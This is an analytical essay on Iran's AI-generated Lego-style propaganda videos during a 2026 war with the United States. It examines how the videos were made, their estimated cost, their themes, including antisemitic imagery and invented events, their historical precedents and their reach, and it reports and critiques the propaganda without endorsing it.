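Something similar happened after the strike on the school in Minab. Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves, and some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called it AI-generated. Rigot and Alimardani report that later checks confirmed it was authentic. Other posts claimed that footage of the school came from Afghanistan or Pakistan, an accusation that would have worked just as well before AI. Chesney and Citron were writing about liars who escape blame for their own acts, but an attacker can also benefit without lying when other people raise the doubts. In this case the United States had carried out the strike, while the people calling the graves fake were opponents of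 the Iranian government, some of whom may have believed what they said.

It is hard to measure how common this has become. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* found more than 5,000 Community Notes that referred to AI in the first weeks of the 2026 war. These were about 7 to 8 percent of all notes, up from 1.5 percent around the 2024 US election. The increase is better evidence that people became more suspicious of AI than that fakes became more common. A note that calls a video AI-generated may be wrong, and the search terms included "bot", so some of the notes were probably about automated accounts.

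### What exposure does to a deepfake and to a cartoon

The Lego-style videos do not blur reality in the same way. In an article reposted by the blog plawiuk (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, said that such cartoons "aren't meant to be perceived as real" but spread political messages very well. Al-Marashi still presents them as third-order simulacra, partly because they have nothing to do with Lego's intentions, but that shows only that the makers borrowed the toys without permission. Although its figures are plastic, "Narrative of Victory" shows the deaths at the Minab school and so conveys more about the human toll of a war than the films from Riyadh did.

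Viewers could still be confused about which of a cartoon's claims are true. RTÉ quotes a TikTok user who had not expected to be "getting my news from Lego videos" this year. The user may have been joking, but anyone who did follow the war that way would have trouble separating reported events from invented ones.

Fact-checkers can discredit a deepfake because it contains a definite claim that they can disprove. Once viewers learn that Tel Aviv is still standing, "Doomsday in Tel Aviv" is no longer evidence that Iran destroyed it. But the correction may come late or miss many of the people who saw the fake. Iranian officials and media repeated the F-35 story for weeks, and the Tehran Times left its video online after fact-checkers had debunked it.

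Critics cannot expose a video as fake footage when it is plainly a cartoon. They can challenge what it implies or reveal who paid for it, but neither is easy with "Narrative of Victory". The video only hints at its claim about the Epstein files, and Iranian state television broadcast it openly.

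## How the Lego-style videos were made, how fast and at what cost

Explosive Media published videos for months before many people watched them. RRM Canada's *Explosive Media*, a study by a Canadian government unit that tracks foreign influence operations, dates the group's Telegram and Instagram accounts to 25 June 2025, the day after the 12-Day War ended. The first clips lasted about a minute and showed human presenters talking in Persian about the war.

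The group's YouTube channel did no better, and most of its clips got a few hundred views at best. Método Viral, a marketing firm's blog that retells a New Yorker interview with the group, describes videos of a young man commenting on the news under a ring light. The channel also ran AI-generated animations about willpower and Iran's water crisis.

### Which film came first

Sources disagree about when the group started. The BBC dates the group's first videos to early 2025, some months earlier than the Canadians' dates for the accounts. The YouTube channel may have been older than the other two accounts.

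The sources also disagree about when the group started making Lego-style videos. NDTV's *As Iran's Lego-Style War Videos Go Viral, Meet The Team Behind Them*, which draws on the New Yorker interview, dates the first ones to the strikes of June 2025. The group's representative said that it resumed them on the second day of the 2026 war. RRM Canada found that the group switched from Persian clips to English-language Lego-style videos on 7 March 2026. That is the safer start date for the series because RRM Canada reviewed the group's Telegram channel, while the earlier dates rely on a spokesman's account.

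It is also uncertain who made "Narrative of Victory", the wordless film about the school in Minab. bne IntelliNews credits Revayat-e Fath, a state institute that shares its name with a 1980s series of war documentaries. The Jerusalem Post also credits the institute, based on an apparent watermark in a film that Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with the IRGC, shared on 10 March. But *revayat-e fath* is also ordinary Persian for "narrative of victory". Explosive Media's representative told the New Yorker that the words were just the Persian title of two of its own videos, "Victory Chronicles" 1 and 2.

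Mohamed Tabriz's *Lego Propaganda* (2026) supports the group's version. It calls the group's first wartime video "Narrative of Conquest" and says it is about the opening attack and Iran's retaliation. *Fath* can mean conquest or victory, so this is probably the same film. The group has a motive to deny a link with the institute because it wants to look independent, but its explanation accounts for both the watermark and the numbering. It is therefore doubtful that the institute made the film, although state television did broadcast it.

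### The main releases

- Early March 2026: "Narrative of Victory" appeared, on 7 March if it was the first of Explosive Media's series.
- 17 March: Explosive Media posted a video for the celebrations at the end of the Iranian year, according to RRM Canada.
- Second half of March: bne IntelliNews lists the three-minute "Victory Chronicles Part 2", in which Iran and its allies close the Strait of Hormuz, and "Trump's Last Gamble", which followed within days. "L.O.S.E.R.", a rap that turns one of Trump's favourite insults on him, also came out around this time.
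- 29 March: "One Vengeance for All" showed missiles dedicated to victims of the United States, as Al Jazeera's *‘Vengeance for all’* describes.
- Early April: The group released a video about the rescue of an American airman and another about Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary. A video about the ceasefire followed on 7 or 8 April.
- 2 May: *Iran’s Latest Viral AI Lego Video Targets Americans* (2026) reports a new film that appealed to Americans who wanted the war to end.
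- By 6 May: The National (2026) described a film in which Trump has a nightmare about the results of bombing Iran and ends up eating a taco. The taco refers to the taunt "Trump Always Chickens Out".
- Later in May: The group released "Trump's Victory Delusion" and a film about the murder of Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister shot in 1986. Terrorism experts told The National that the Palme film contained a veiled threat to Sweden's present leaders.
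- July: The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer* reports videos that threatened Loomer, a pro-Israel American activist, and other supporters of Israel.

The group was still seeking publicity in the autumn. One member gave an interview to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN on 30 November. Two days later, Press TV's *Iranian animation studio explosive media featured in World’s 500 Most Influential Muslims* (2026) celebrated the group's inclusion in that annual publication.

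### Script, song, pictures and edit

Explosive Media keeps a running list of ideas and begins every film with a script. The team then uses AI to generate footage and a matching song, and combines them in editing software. A member described this process to The Verge, according to AIChief's *Iranian Lego AI creators credit 'heart' for viral success*.

The makers have said little about the middle stage, but AI video models usually generate clips of a few seconds, so a two-minute film needs dozens. For each shot, someone describes the scene in words or supplies a still picture, then checks the result for errors, such as a hat that has changed colour since the last shot or a missile flying the wrong way. If there are any, they rewrite the instruction and try again. The editor later trims the usable clips to fit the song.

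Toy figures make AI video easier to produce. A Lego figure has claws for hands, so a model can't give it the wrong number of fingers, and its painted face and stiff legs are simple enough to look much the same from shot to shot. AIChief notes that viewers can follow the characters even without sound. The member explained the choice of Lego by saying that "it doesn't require extreme realism", and he also called it "a universal language".

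Later interviews added almost nothing about method. In July, *Iran's Lego team* (Thoma, 2026) published the group's answers to a Greek activist, who had asked why the videos became popular. The group put "God's grace" first among the reasons. Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026) reports that the November interview with CGTN dealt with money and independence.

The group has confirmed that it uses generative AI and editing software, but it does not name a product in the interviews. 404 Media wrote in March that nobody outside the group knew which tools it used. Mohamed Tabriz mentions Google's Veo 3, but as a tool used to make the fake war footage of 2025. NUS Middle East Institute's *Iran's Plastic Propaganda Coup* attributes the Lego clips and the Iranian embassies' memes to "simple, off-the-shelf AI models and consumer apps". The claim is plausible because widely available tools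 could produce such films by then, but it does not identify a particular model.

It is also unclear how much of the writing the team does itself. Al Jazeera refers to "bespoke lyrics", while AIChief calls the lyrics AI-generated. Both could be true if someone on the team drafts verses with a chatbot and rewrites them.

### Two minutes of film in a day

Small Wars Journal's *Legos at War* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for the group as saying, "Working full time, we can produce a two-minute video in about 24 hours." The group told the BBC it had fewer than ten people, while Al Jazeera reported ten, all aged 19 to 25.

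The makers supplied these figures themselves, and they have a reason to look quick and small. Ars Technica's *Pro-Iran Explosive Media trolls Trump with AI-generated Lego cartoons* (2026), which republishes a WIRED article, counts more than a dozen videos from the start of the war to 7 April, or about one every three days. Mohamed Tabriz reports at least two a week. Both rates are consistent with the claim that a video takes 24 hours, but they don't confirm it, because a team that needed three days for each video could have kept up either pace.

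The dates of individual films give only rough limits on how long they took to make. If "Narrative of Victory" came out on 7 March, it followed the strike on the school by a week. US forces rescued the airman on 4 April, and AIChief was describing the group's version of the rescue by 10 April, though the group may have finished that film much sooner.

Even a film made in 24 hours is slow compared with the German radio bulletins of 1940. But it seems to be new for a small team to respond to the week's news with animation, which normally takes months to make.

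### The ceasefire video

The group published a video about the ceasefire "before any official announcements", according to the BBC, and "shortly after" news of the truce, according to an AFP report carried by TPI Media Group. Both accounts could be right, since news of a deal often gets out before governments confirm it.

The WIRED article is harder to reconcile with the BBC's account. On the evening of 7 April, Trump announced that he would not carry out his threat to wipe out "a whole civilization". Ars Technica reports that minutes later the team was still putting the finishing touches to its latest video. Trump's announcement was official, so the BBC may have meant a different video or a later announcement, perhaps Tehran's. None of the three reports gives the exact time the video was posted.

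If a film takes a day to make, the team must have begun this one before Trump spoke. The video therefore doesn't show that the group could respond to a surprise within minutes.

A better explanation is that the team made most of the film in advance and left the ending until it knew what would happen. The scenes that WIRED describes include Trump plotting with Gulf leaders and throwing a chair at his generals, and Iranian officials pressing a button labelled "back to the stone age". None of them depends on a ceasefire. Pakistan was mediating and Trump had made a public threat, so the team could guess that the next big news would be either a truce or a much larger attack.

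The group admits that the Iranian government is a customer, so an official could also have told the team which ending to use. But the team would still have had to do the day's work after a last-minute tip, and a well-prepared team would not have needed one. The timing alone is weak evidence of a link to the negotiators.

### What two minutes might have cost

Explosive Media has not published its accounts, so any cost figure is an estimate. The estimate below is for a 120-second film and assumes that the team generates five seconds of video for every second it keeps, or 600 seconds in all.

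Prices differ widely between models. In September 2025 Google cut its price for developers to $0.40 per second of Veo 3 video and $0.15 for a faster version. OpenAI's Sora 2 started at $0.10 per second, but *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) calls that model "now-defunct". The estimate uses the $0.40 rate and is only rough, because that price is more than a year old and the group's model is unknown.

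The wage portion of the estimate is based on ten people each working the full 24 hours at $5 an hour. Both the hours and the rate are deliberately high, since presumably not everyone worked the whole time and few Iranian workers earned that much.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generated video | 600 seconds at $0.40 | $240 |
| Song generator and editing software | One film's share of monthly subscriptions | $50 |
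| Wages | 240 hours at $5 | $1,200 |
| Total | | $1,490 |

This comes to about $12 for each finished second, and four-fifths of it is wages, so the total depends much more on the price of labour than on the price of the AI model. If the team threw away nine seconds for every one it kept, the generated video would still cost only $480. If three people made the film instead of ten, wages would fall to $360. At an American wage of $40 an hour, the total would be almost $10,000.

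The estimate leaves out computers, rent, abandoned films and the months of work that found no audience. The group may also have paid more or less than the list price for its tools. The leading American AI companies don't sell to customers in Iran, so the group would have needed a middleman, a foreign account, a Chinese supplier or a free model running on its own machines.

Conventional animation costs far more. *The Lego Movie* (2014) reportedly cost about $60 million for about 100 minutes, or $10,000 a second. A fair comparison is difficult because that money also paid for famous voices and a level of detail that Explosive Media does not attempt. According to Animation Magazine, the animators used more than 15 million digital bricks and 183 different minifigures, and could adjust the scuffs and fingerprints on them. Someone using a video model has much less control over such details.

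A closer match is a shorter production, Lego's advert with the actor Tom Holland, which took 21 weeks to make, according to LEGO's *How we made ‘Never Stop Playing’ with Tom Holland*. At 40 hours a week and $5 an hour, 21 weeks of work by the ten Iranians would have cost $42,000 in wages alone, about 28 times the estimate for the AI film. But Lego's advert also involved live filming, costumes and prosthetics, and a conventional animator in a hurry could make something cruder in much less time. The saving is probably large, but its size depends on how good the alternative film would have to be.

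Other examples also suggest that such videos don't require a large studio. Al Jazeera names two other creators of similar films, PersiaBoi and Southern Punk, and a Pakistani outlet that made its own version before the talks in Islamabad. In July the New York Post identified a nurse in Milwaukee as the maker of viral Lego-style clips praising Iran, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Автором иранских пропагандистских видео в стиле LEGO оказался медбрат из США* (2026).

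Explosive Media has several ways to recover its costs. It told Al Jazeera that it sells finished videos to media organisations, some of them tied to the state, and The National reports that it asks fans for cryptocurrency. According to Gooya News, a member said in the CGTN interview that the group also makes money from music sales and licensing. He also said that an American serviceman donates part of his monthly pay, a claim that would be good propaganda even if it were false.

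### What AI did not make cheap

The group's early failures are the best evidence that cheap pictures were not enough to attract viewers. It was already publishing AI-generated animations in 2025, and hardly anyone watched them. By March 2026 it had changed the language, subject and style, and there was a war that people around the world were following.

The White House had far more money and could use any AI model on the market. Yet Marc Owen Jones, who studies online media at Northwestern University in Qatar, told Al Jazeera that American propaganda was just "explosions with Hollywood films cut through them". He thought the Iranian videos were better because they had detail and a story. AI can perform a rap in seconds, but someone still has to choose "loser" as the insult to throw back at Trump and reject the verses that aren't funny.

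Researchers disagree about how much AI contributed to the team's knowledge of the United States. Emma Briant, who studies propaganda, told the BBC that tools trained largely on Western data are ideal for making "culturally appropriate" content, which authoritarian governments used to lack. Analysts who spoke to McNeil instead credited a decades-long Iranian state programme of propaganda against the United States and Israel. Briant's argument works best for general matters, such as how an American rap song sounds, but the videos also covered disputes that were only days or weeks old. Small Wars Journal points out that Iranian messaging put more emphasis on Israel's influence over Washington after Americans began arguing about it more. A chatbot with web search could have found that argument, but the team still had to choose it over the many others in the news.

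Internet access was the scarcest resource, and most Iranians couldn't buy it. The authorities cut off access when the strikes began on 28 February, and it started to return only on 26 May, 87 days later. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access worldwide, told The National that it had never recorded a longer shutdown of this kind. Throughout the shutdown, Explosive Media published on foreign platforms and answered foreign reporters.

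Mahsa Alimardani of the human-rights group WITNESS told McNeil that anyone with the bandwidth to generate and upload such videos must be cooperating with the government, officially or unofficially. The videos probably didn't require much data. At ten megabits per second, the 600 seconds of generated video in the estimate would come to about 750 megabytes, and a team running a model on its own computers would have to upload only the finished film. But even a small upload required a working internet connection, which very few people in Iran had.

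The group's representative told the BBC that he could speak to its reporters on a video call because the government had granted him "journalist internet". At least one member therefore had a government-approved connection while most of the country was offline. His explanation covered only the call, not how the team uploaded its films. The uploads alone do not prove that the team had permission to go online, because some Iranians got round the shutdown with smuggled satellite terminals.

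## What the videos say and which older propaganda said it

Al-Marashi writes in Business Day that "information warfare is as old as conflict itself", which implies that Explosive Media's videos said old things in a new medium. This claim is so broad that it can hardly be wrong, because almost any threat or insult resembles one used in an earlier war. It is easier to test a stricter version, in which a technique counts as unchanged only if an older campaign used it for the same purpose on the same kind of audience.

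Marc Owen Jones told Al Jazeera that Iran knew it could not win militarily, so its best hope was for public opinion to press the United States to stop. The main audience for the Lego-style videos was therefore the American public. Kelsey Atherton, chief editor at the Center for International Policy, a Washington think tank, told 404 Media that the makers also wanted American soldiers to quit. A leaflet for soldiers is only partly comparable to a video that civilians watch at home.

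### George Floyd and the leaflets for Black soldiers

One video shows George Floyd, the Black man whom a Minneapolis police officer killed in 2020, under a policeman's boot. The song says Iran is "standing here for everyone your system ever wronged", according to the BBC.

Atherton likened such appeals to the pamphlets North Vietnam used to try to make Black soldiers defect. In them, North Vietnam told the soldiers that their real fight was against racism at home, as Hanoi Hannah did on the radio during the Detroit riots. Germany had tried this in September 1918 with leaflets aimed at the Black soldiers of the US Army's 92nd Division. The Germans asked whether the men could eat in the same restaurants as white Americans, and whether a democracy allowed lynching. They invited the men to cross over, claiming that Germans treated Black people as gentlemen.

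Those leaflets went to soldiers in the field, whereas Radio Free Dixie had an audience closer to that of the videos. Robert F. Williams, a Black American activist in exile, broadcast it from Havana to the American South in the early 1960s, mixing jazz and soul with attacks on segregation. But his main aim was to get Black Americans to resist racism, not to stop a war. Strictly speaking, neither case is a full precedent, because the leaflets match the videos only in purpose and the broadcasts only in audience. Still, both elements are so well documented that it would be odd to call the technique new.

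The German leaflet of 1918 did not mention that German troops had killed tens of thousands of Herero and Nama people between 1904 and 1908 in what is now Namibia. Explosive Media likewise offers solidarity to a victim of American police but not to the protesters whom Iran's security forces killed before the war. HRANA, a US-based human rights group, counts at least 7,000 dead civilians. Explosive Media's spokesman, whom the BBC calls Mr Explosive, dismissed the protests as a "coup" that Trump had funded.

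The rap soundtracks also caused an argument. Simon Howard, a psychologist at the University of Miami, told Word In Black that Iran chose hip-hop deliberately because it was a "global language of resistance and identity". Brittany Bell Surratt of the Hip Hop Caucus, an American campaign group, objected that AI copies the sound without the experience of the people who created it. Trịnh Thị Ngọ had also used American music against Americans, but she played records by American and British musicians.

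### Whose war it is

In "L.O.S.E.R.", a toy Trump wearing a king's crown stands on a chessboard among his soldiers while a rapper blames him for sending them to the slaughter. According to RTÉ, the film then cuts to Netanyahu thumping his fists as the rapper says "bleeding for your puppet while you shaking in your suite". The rapper is addressing Trump, so the words literally make Netanyahu the puppet, but the pictures of Netanyahu raging and Trump covered in sweat suggest that Trump is the puppet. On either reading, the video's message is that Americans are dying for Israel's benefit.

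Propagandists often try to split allies by telling one that the other is exploiting it. In the first winter of the Second World War, German propagandists warned French soldiers that Britain would fight to the last Frenchman. Later, they used leaflets to tell British soldiers at the front that well-paid Americans in England were chasing their women. These leaflets played on jealousy between armies, whereas the Lego scene is about who profits from the war.

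Fred Kaltenbach, an Iowan who worked for German state radio, is a better precedent. In 1940 and 1941 he addressed broadcast "letters" to friends in Iowa and urged Americans not to fight Britain's war. Like Explosive Media, he told American civilians that they would be dying for an ally. The technique counts as a precedent despite a small difference in aim, since Kaltenbach wanted to keep the United States out of a war and Explosive Media wanted to get it out of one.

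### Blood, Baal and the charge of antisemitism

German propaganda blamed Britain and also told Americans that Jews had manipulated President Roosevelt. One series of leaflets for American troops followed a Jewish profiteer, Sam Levy, who gets rich on war contracts and pursues a soldier's fiancée.

Many Americans argued that Netanyahu drew Trump into the war, and that claim about two politicians is not antisemitic in itself. But one video shows Netanyahu drinking blood, and another, which Al-Marashi describes, shows him and Trump worshipping the Canaanite god Baal. Atherton saw "a cartoonish antisemitism" in how the videos attributed the two men's ordinary hawkishness to supernatural evil.

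Mr Explosive rejected the charge when the BBC put it to him. "Our videos are not antisemitic; our videos are anti-Zionist," he said. He defended the blood-drinking as a way of highlighting "atrocities committed by" Netanyahu.

Since the Middle Ages, people have accused Jews of murdering Christian children for their blood, and mobs have killed Jews over it. The Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* devoted a special issue to the accusation in 1934. Showing a Jewish leader drinking blood, in a series that keeps returning to dead children, repeats the accusation whether or not the makers intended it. They may not have, since cartoonists have drawn plenty of leaders covered in blood. Mr Explosive's answer was about whom the group opposes and did not address the image.

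The themes were also familiar in official Iranian circles before AI video generators existed. Tel Aviv University's *The Offline Origins of Iranian ‘Slopaganda’* describes an earlier conference on Palestine where clerics and officials affiliated with the IRGC met the Russian ideologue Aleksandr Dugin and American conspiracy writers. They discussed "satanism" and alleged Zionist control of US foreign policy. The conference makes it less likely that Explosive Media arrived at these themes by chance while making jokes about Epstein, though it doesn't show that the group took its ideas from there.

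### Making a leader ridiculous

According to The New World, one of the first videos shows Trump, Netanyahu and the devil sitting at a table writing a "Ceasefire Request", which Iran's commanders rip up. Nobody in the film argues with Trump. The makers might not need to argue with him because, as RTÉ's *How Iran turned Lego videos and social media memes into weapons* explains, once people expect a leader to be absurd, they hear his threats as tantrums.

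The article supports this with research on the "pratfall effect", which doesn't fit the claim well. In the original 1966 experiment, students listened to recordings of a man answering quiz questions, and in some of them he spilled coffee on himself. The students liked a very able man more when he had the accident and a mediocre one less. By that logic, showing Trump as a bungler could make people who already admire him like him more.

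In an Iranian parody of the Pixar film *Inside Out*, demons in Trump's head demand that he lie. 404 Media compares it to a Second World War poster that shows an X-ray of Hitler's brain full of skeletons and snakes. A British film from 1942 is closer in style. Charles Ridley, of the Ministry of Information, re-edited footage of Hitler and his marching troops so that they seemed to dance to "The Lambeth Walk", a popular tune. The film was about two minutes long and very funny. But it played to British and American audiences, who already disliked Hitler, and few Germans are likely to have seen the poster.

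From 1940, the BBC's German service broadcast the letters of Corporal Adolf Hirnschal, a character invented by the Austrian exile Robert Lucas. Hirnschal praised the Führer so extravagantly that the praise became an insult. Like the Lego videos of Trump, the letters used humour to lower an enemy leader in the eyes of his own people. But Germans could go to prison for listening, while Americans could watch the videos in public.

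### The dead children of Minab

Governments have often used the enemy's atrocities to stir up their own people or win over neutrals, as Britain did with German crimes in Belgium in 1914. "Narrative of Victory" does this too, but it also shows the classroom in Minab to citizens of the country that bombed it. Republic World's *In Propaganda Push, Iran Releases Lego-Style Animation Remembering Minab School Victims* (2026) treats the film as a question about whether a democracy should have bombed a school.

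North Vietnam had made the same appeal to the American public. In December 1966 it let Harrison Salisbury of the New York Times into Hanoi, where he reported that American bombs had hit civilian areas, contrary to what Washington had been saying. Salisbury had taken some of his casualty figures from a North Vietnamese pamphlet without at first saying so, and the Pentagon's defenders used this to criticize his reporting. Iraq did something similar in 1991 when it let foreign crews film the dead at the Amiriyah shelter. Both governments wanted Americans to see what American bombs had done.

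Hanoi and Baghdad needed foreign journalists to carry their message, and editors could check or cut it. Explosive Media could stage the scene itself and choose what viewers saw before it. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Why Iranian Propaganda Is Getting Uncomfortably Good* argues that the toys put viewers in a playful mood, so they are unprepared when a child's backpack appears in the rubble. Lego also suits the subject. One person told Al Jazeera that the war had "opened with an atrocity against Iranian children", and that parents and children everywhere recognise Lego.

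The EurAsian Times reported that Iran's embassy in Ghana shared another Lego-style video on 1 May, in which a nurse saves newborns from a bombed hospital. Nayirah's false testimony in 1990 also centred on babies in a hospital. The image is powerful whether or not the event took place, so it is worth checking each case separately.

Other videos add victims from elsewhere. In one that the Russian state broadcaster RT shared, a Native American, a boy in Hiroshima and a schoolgirl in Minab all stare at the sky. The NUS Middle East Institute describes another in which missiles marked "For Hiroshima" and "For Flight 655" fly towards their targets. Flight 655 was an Iranian airliner that the American warship USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board.

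The institute points out that the makers leave out Flight 752, the Ukrainian airliner that Iran's own forces shot down after it took off from Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. The two cases are so alike that the omission seems deliberate. A viewer who knows only about the first case learns something true about the United States but gets a false impression of Iran.

### The captured pilot

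The makers sometimes invent events. One clip shows Iranian forces capturing the pilot of a downed American fighter jet. According to US officials, special forces rescued the airman from a remote, mountainous part of Iran on 4 April, and he was later treated in Kuwait.

When the BBC raised this, Mr Explosive replied that "possibly there was no lost pilot" and that the Americans had come to steal uranium. He offered no evidence, and his answer undermined his own group's video, which claimed that Iran had captured the pilot. The inconsistency may not matter much for propaganda, since either story can lead viewers to think that Washington lied about the rescue.

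At least one influencer, the TikTok user @newswithsteph, preferred the uranium story. She told her American viewers that the Lego videos had been "shockingly accurate so far" and had broken the news about the mission. She was vouching for an unsupported claim because she believed the group had been right about other things. Sefton Delmer's German-language stations had relied on listeners to reason the same way, surrounding made-up stories with correct football scores.

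Delmer also hid who was speaking, whereas Explosive Media used its own name in these videos. Hanoi Hannah is the better match because her listeners knew that she worked for the enemy. Her station mixed real casualty lists with false reports of destroyed American divisions. For the same purpose, Explosive Media shows Iranian missiles flattening recognisable power stations and airports around the Gulf, most of which had suffered only limited damage. Hannah's audience of soldiers could sometimes check that their division still existed, but the videos also reach civilians thousands of miles away who could not see the damage for themselves.

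Iranian media had claimed before, in June 2025, that Iran had captured Israeli F-35 pilots, but they never showed the confessions they had promised. The Lego version had an advantage because nobody expected it to show a real pilot.

### Mickey Mouse in the cockpit

Al-Marashi's history leaves out animated propaganda, the most obvious predecessor of the Lego-style videos. By the 1930s, propagandists were putting the enemy's cartoon characters into their films.

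In the 1934 Japanese short *Picture Book 1936*, a mouse who looks very like Mickey Mouse leads an attack on a Pacific island inhabited by dolls and toy animals. Heroes from Japanese folk tales climb out of a book and drive him off. The title refers to the year treaties limiting the size of the Japanese and American navies were due to expire. In *Momotaro's Sea Eagles* (1943), a film about the attack on Pearl Harbor, a drunken American sailor is recognisably Bluto, the bully from the Popeye cartoons.

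*Nimbus Libéré*, a grimmer film, was made in occupied France in 1944. Professor Nimbus, a French comic-strip character, and his family listen to a radio announcer in London who promises that the Allies are coming to free them. The announcer is drawn as an antisemitic caricature. Bombers flown by Mickey Mouse, Donald Duck and Popeye then blow up the house, and Death appears over the ruins, laughing. Allied raids killed tens of thousands of French civilians, so the film, like "Narrative of Victory", used borrowed characters to make a point about real bombing.

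None of these films passes the test, because they were made for Japanese and French audiences. They turned characters those audiences loved into frightening or foolish ones, whereas Iran addressed Americans in a style they loved. The first close match is China's *Once Upon a Virus*, which the state news agency Xinhua released in 2020. In it, toy terracotta warriors warn the Statue of Liberty about the coronavirus, and she keeps contradicting herself and ends up on a drip. Xinhua made the video in English and posted it on platforms that China blocks, so it was plainly meant for foreigners. Its purpose, however, was to shift blame for the pandemic, not to end a war.

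404 Media reports that in 2025, before an election in Moldova, Russian propagandists circulated pictures of fake Lego sets showing soldiers' funerals, presumably to suggest that the wrong vote would lead to war. These were still images, and someone might have believed the sets were real, whereas nobody takes the Lego Trump in Iran's videos for real.

The Lego figures are only loosely the enemy's own characters, because Lego is Danish. *The Lego Movie*, however, is a Hollywood film about ordinary people who resist a tyrant, a businessman who has become president. An Iranian cleric, Shahab Moradi, had already mocked America for having only fictional heroes. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020, he asked on television whether Iran was supposed to take out Spider-Man and SpongeBob in return.

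### Dabashi and the Iranian tradition

The videos may have Iranian predecessors as well as German and Japanese ones. In *Beyond Propaganda*, published on 1 May 2026, Hamid Dabashi of Columbia University argues that Western media dismiss the videos as mere propaganda when they have "a long and complex genealogy" in Iranian culture and politics. Dabashi had earlier co-written *Staging a Revolution*, a study of the posters and murals of the 1979 revolution.

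The best evidence for an Iranian lineage comes from the 1980–1988 war with Iraq, when Iranian state television showed *Ravayat-e Fath* ("Narrative of Victory"), a documentary series in which Morteza Avini filmed volunteers at the front and narrated in a quiet, mystical voice. Abbasian writes in *Illuminationist Cinema* that Avini wanted a new film language based on Islamic mysticism and revolutionary Shi'ism. bne IntelliNews and other outlets credit the film to a state-run institute with the same name as the series, and if they are right, the match is no coincidence. Explosive Media, which claims the film as its own, says the words "Narrative of Victory" are only a title.

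Shia imagery is stronger evidence. Shia Muslims mourn Husayn ibn Ali, a grandson of the Prophet Muhammad. The army of the caliph Yazid killed him and most of his small band of companions at Karbala in 680. Husayn appears in several of the group's videos, and Mr Explosive had a green-feathered helmet associated with him on his desk during his BBC interview. "Narrative of Victory" also follows the pattern of the Karbala story. A powerful tyrant kills innocent people, a witness weeps over what they leave behind, and grief turns into a demand for vengeance.

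*Everything is Shock and Awesome* (2026), by Narges Bajoghli, an anthropologist who has studied the IRGC's media for almost two decades, describes a change from the older productions. She remembers those as "heavy, elegiac" and says the new ones no longer invoke Karbala when addressing Western audiences, but talk about occupation and genocide instead. The filmmakers of the 1980s had fought as teenagers and made films about martyrs, while their successors grew up online and wanted to show Iran as the victor. She thinks that killings of senior figures over the previous 18 months sped up the change by removing older men who had told the younger filmmakers their work wasn't serious enough.

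Even so, she calls the Lego animations the "latest iteration" of the tradition that Dabashi documented. IranWire, a news site run by Iranian journalists abroad, describes them as a move away from traditional propaganda. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as the tradition. The videos broke with the slow, mournful films made for believers, but they still used images of victims to rally people against a stronger enemy, and they included Husayn's helmet for viewers who recognised it.

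Dabashi's account is compatible with Al-Marashi's, because the videos' makers can learn from Iranian television how to tell a story of martyrdom and still use it to influence Americans, as North Vietnam used the bombing of Hanoi. But Dabashi overreaches in treating a long cultural history as a reason not to call the videos propaganda. Avini's documentaries had a serious theory of cinema behind them, and they were still propaganda, because state television broadcast them to support a war.

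### English without a native speaker

A shared tradition helps with viewers in Iran, but an insult in a foreign language is easy to get wrong. Older broadcasters found people who knew the audience, because without them they risked sounding stilted. Germany had Joyce and Kaltenbach, and North Vietnam had a presenter who had taken up English to watch Hollywood films without subtitles.

Emma Briant told the BBC that AI can now supply some of this knowledge. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it in English and from Western websites. By learning to predict that text, a model picks up which insults sound current, how a rap verse rhymes and what Americans find funny about their politicians. Someone in Tehran can describe an idea in Persian and ask for ten versions in American slang. Image and video models have similarly learned what a Hollywood chase or a Pixar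 face looks like. The user only needs to know these conventions well enough to recognise a good result.

Bajoghli instead credits the makers' upbringing. She says they grew up with the same films and memes as their audience, and "you don't appropriate a language you grew up speaking". An analyst who spoke to RFE/RL mentioned a third source, sympathetic Americans who apparently suggest what to put in the next video. The analyst also said Iran had used AI on foreign audiences for years without much success, which suggests the tools alone were not enough.

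The explanations are compatible if AI mostly helps with execution. A model can turn a rough joke into idiomatic English, but the state agency Xinhua wrote a pointed English script for *Once Upon a Virus* in 2020 without one, presumably because it had skilled English speakers on staff. AI lets a team of fewer than ten people manage with less of that help, which matters more for a small studio than for a government.

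### Why the Mongols are a poor ancestor

Al-Marashi mentions the Mongols mainly to show how old psychological warfare is, but an example from twelve centuries earlier is much more like a Lego-style video. In the winter of 41 to 40 BC, Octavian, the future emperor Augustus, besieged Lucius Antonius in Perusia, now Perugia. Slingers on both sides hurled lead bullets with insults on them. Some mocked Lucius for being bald, and others made obscene suggestions about Octavian. The missiles marked "For Hiroshima" follow the same custom of putting messages on weapons.

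The Mongols' threats depended on an army that had already carried out similar threats elsewhere. Iran could not conquer any part of the United States, and in its videos it asked Americans to stop supporting a war that their own side was supposed to be winning. Its jokes about Trump could work without a military victory as long as the audience laughed, so the government could use them effectively even though it had just lost its supreme leader.

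Mockery is especially useful to the side with weaker forces, because that side is less able to make a credible threat to destroy its enemy and has to rely more on making that enemy look foolish, cruel or badly led. Stronger sides use mockery too. Octavian's men were winning at Perusia when they mocked their enemies, and the White House posted jokes throughout the 2026 war.

The videos do contain threats, and in this respect the Mongol comparison is partly right. Iran had fired missiles at its Gulf neighbours and closed the Strait of Hormuz, so a film of burning airports could remind people there of what it might do next. The makers exaggerated the damage, just as Baha al-Mulk exaggerated seven horsemen into seven thousand. In July they moved from threatening states to threatening individuals, with videos aimed at Laura Loomer and other supporters of Israel, The Jerusalem Post reported. Any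 fear those videos caused would have come from Iran's record of plots against its critics abroad.

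## How many people the videos reached, and through whom

RRM Canada, a Canadian government unit, estimates that at least 83 million users worldwide viewed the Lego-style videos in March 2026, and that the likely total for the month was 200 million. It also thinks the videos were probably the most widely viewed foreign information operation since the start of the year.

### Eighty-three million users or views

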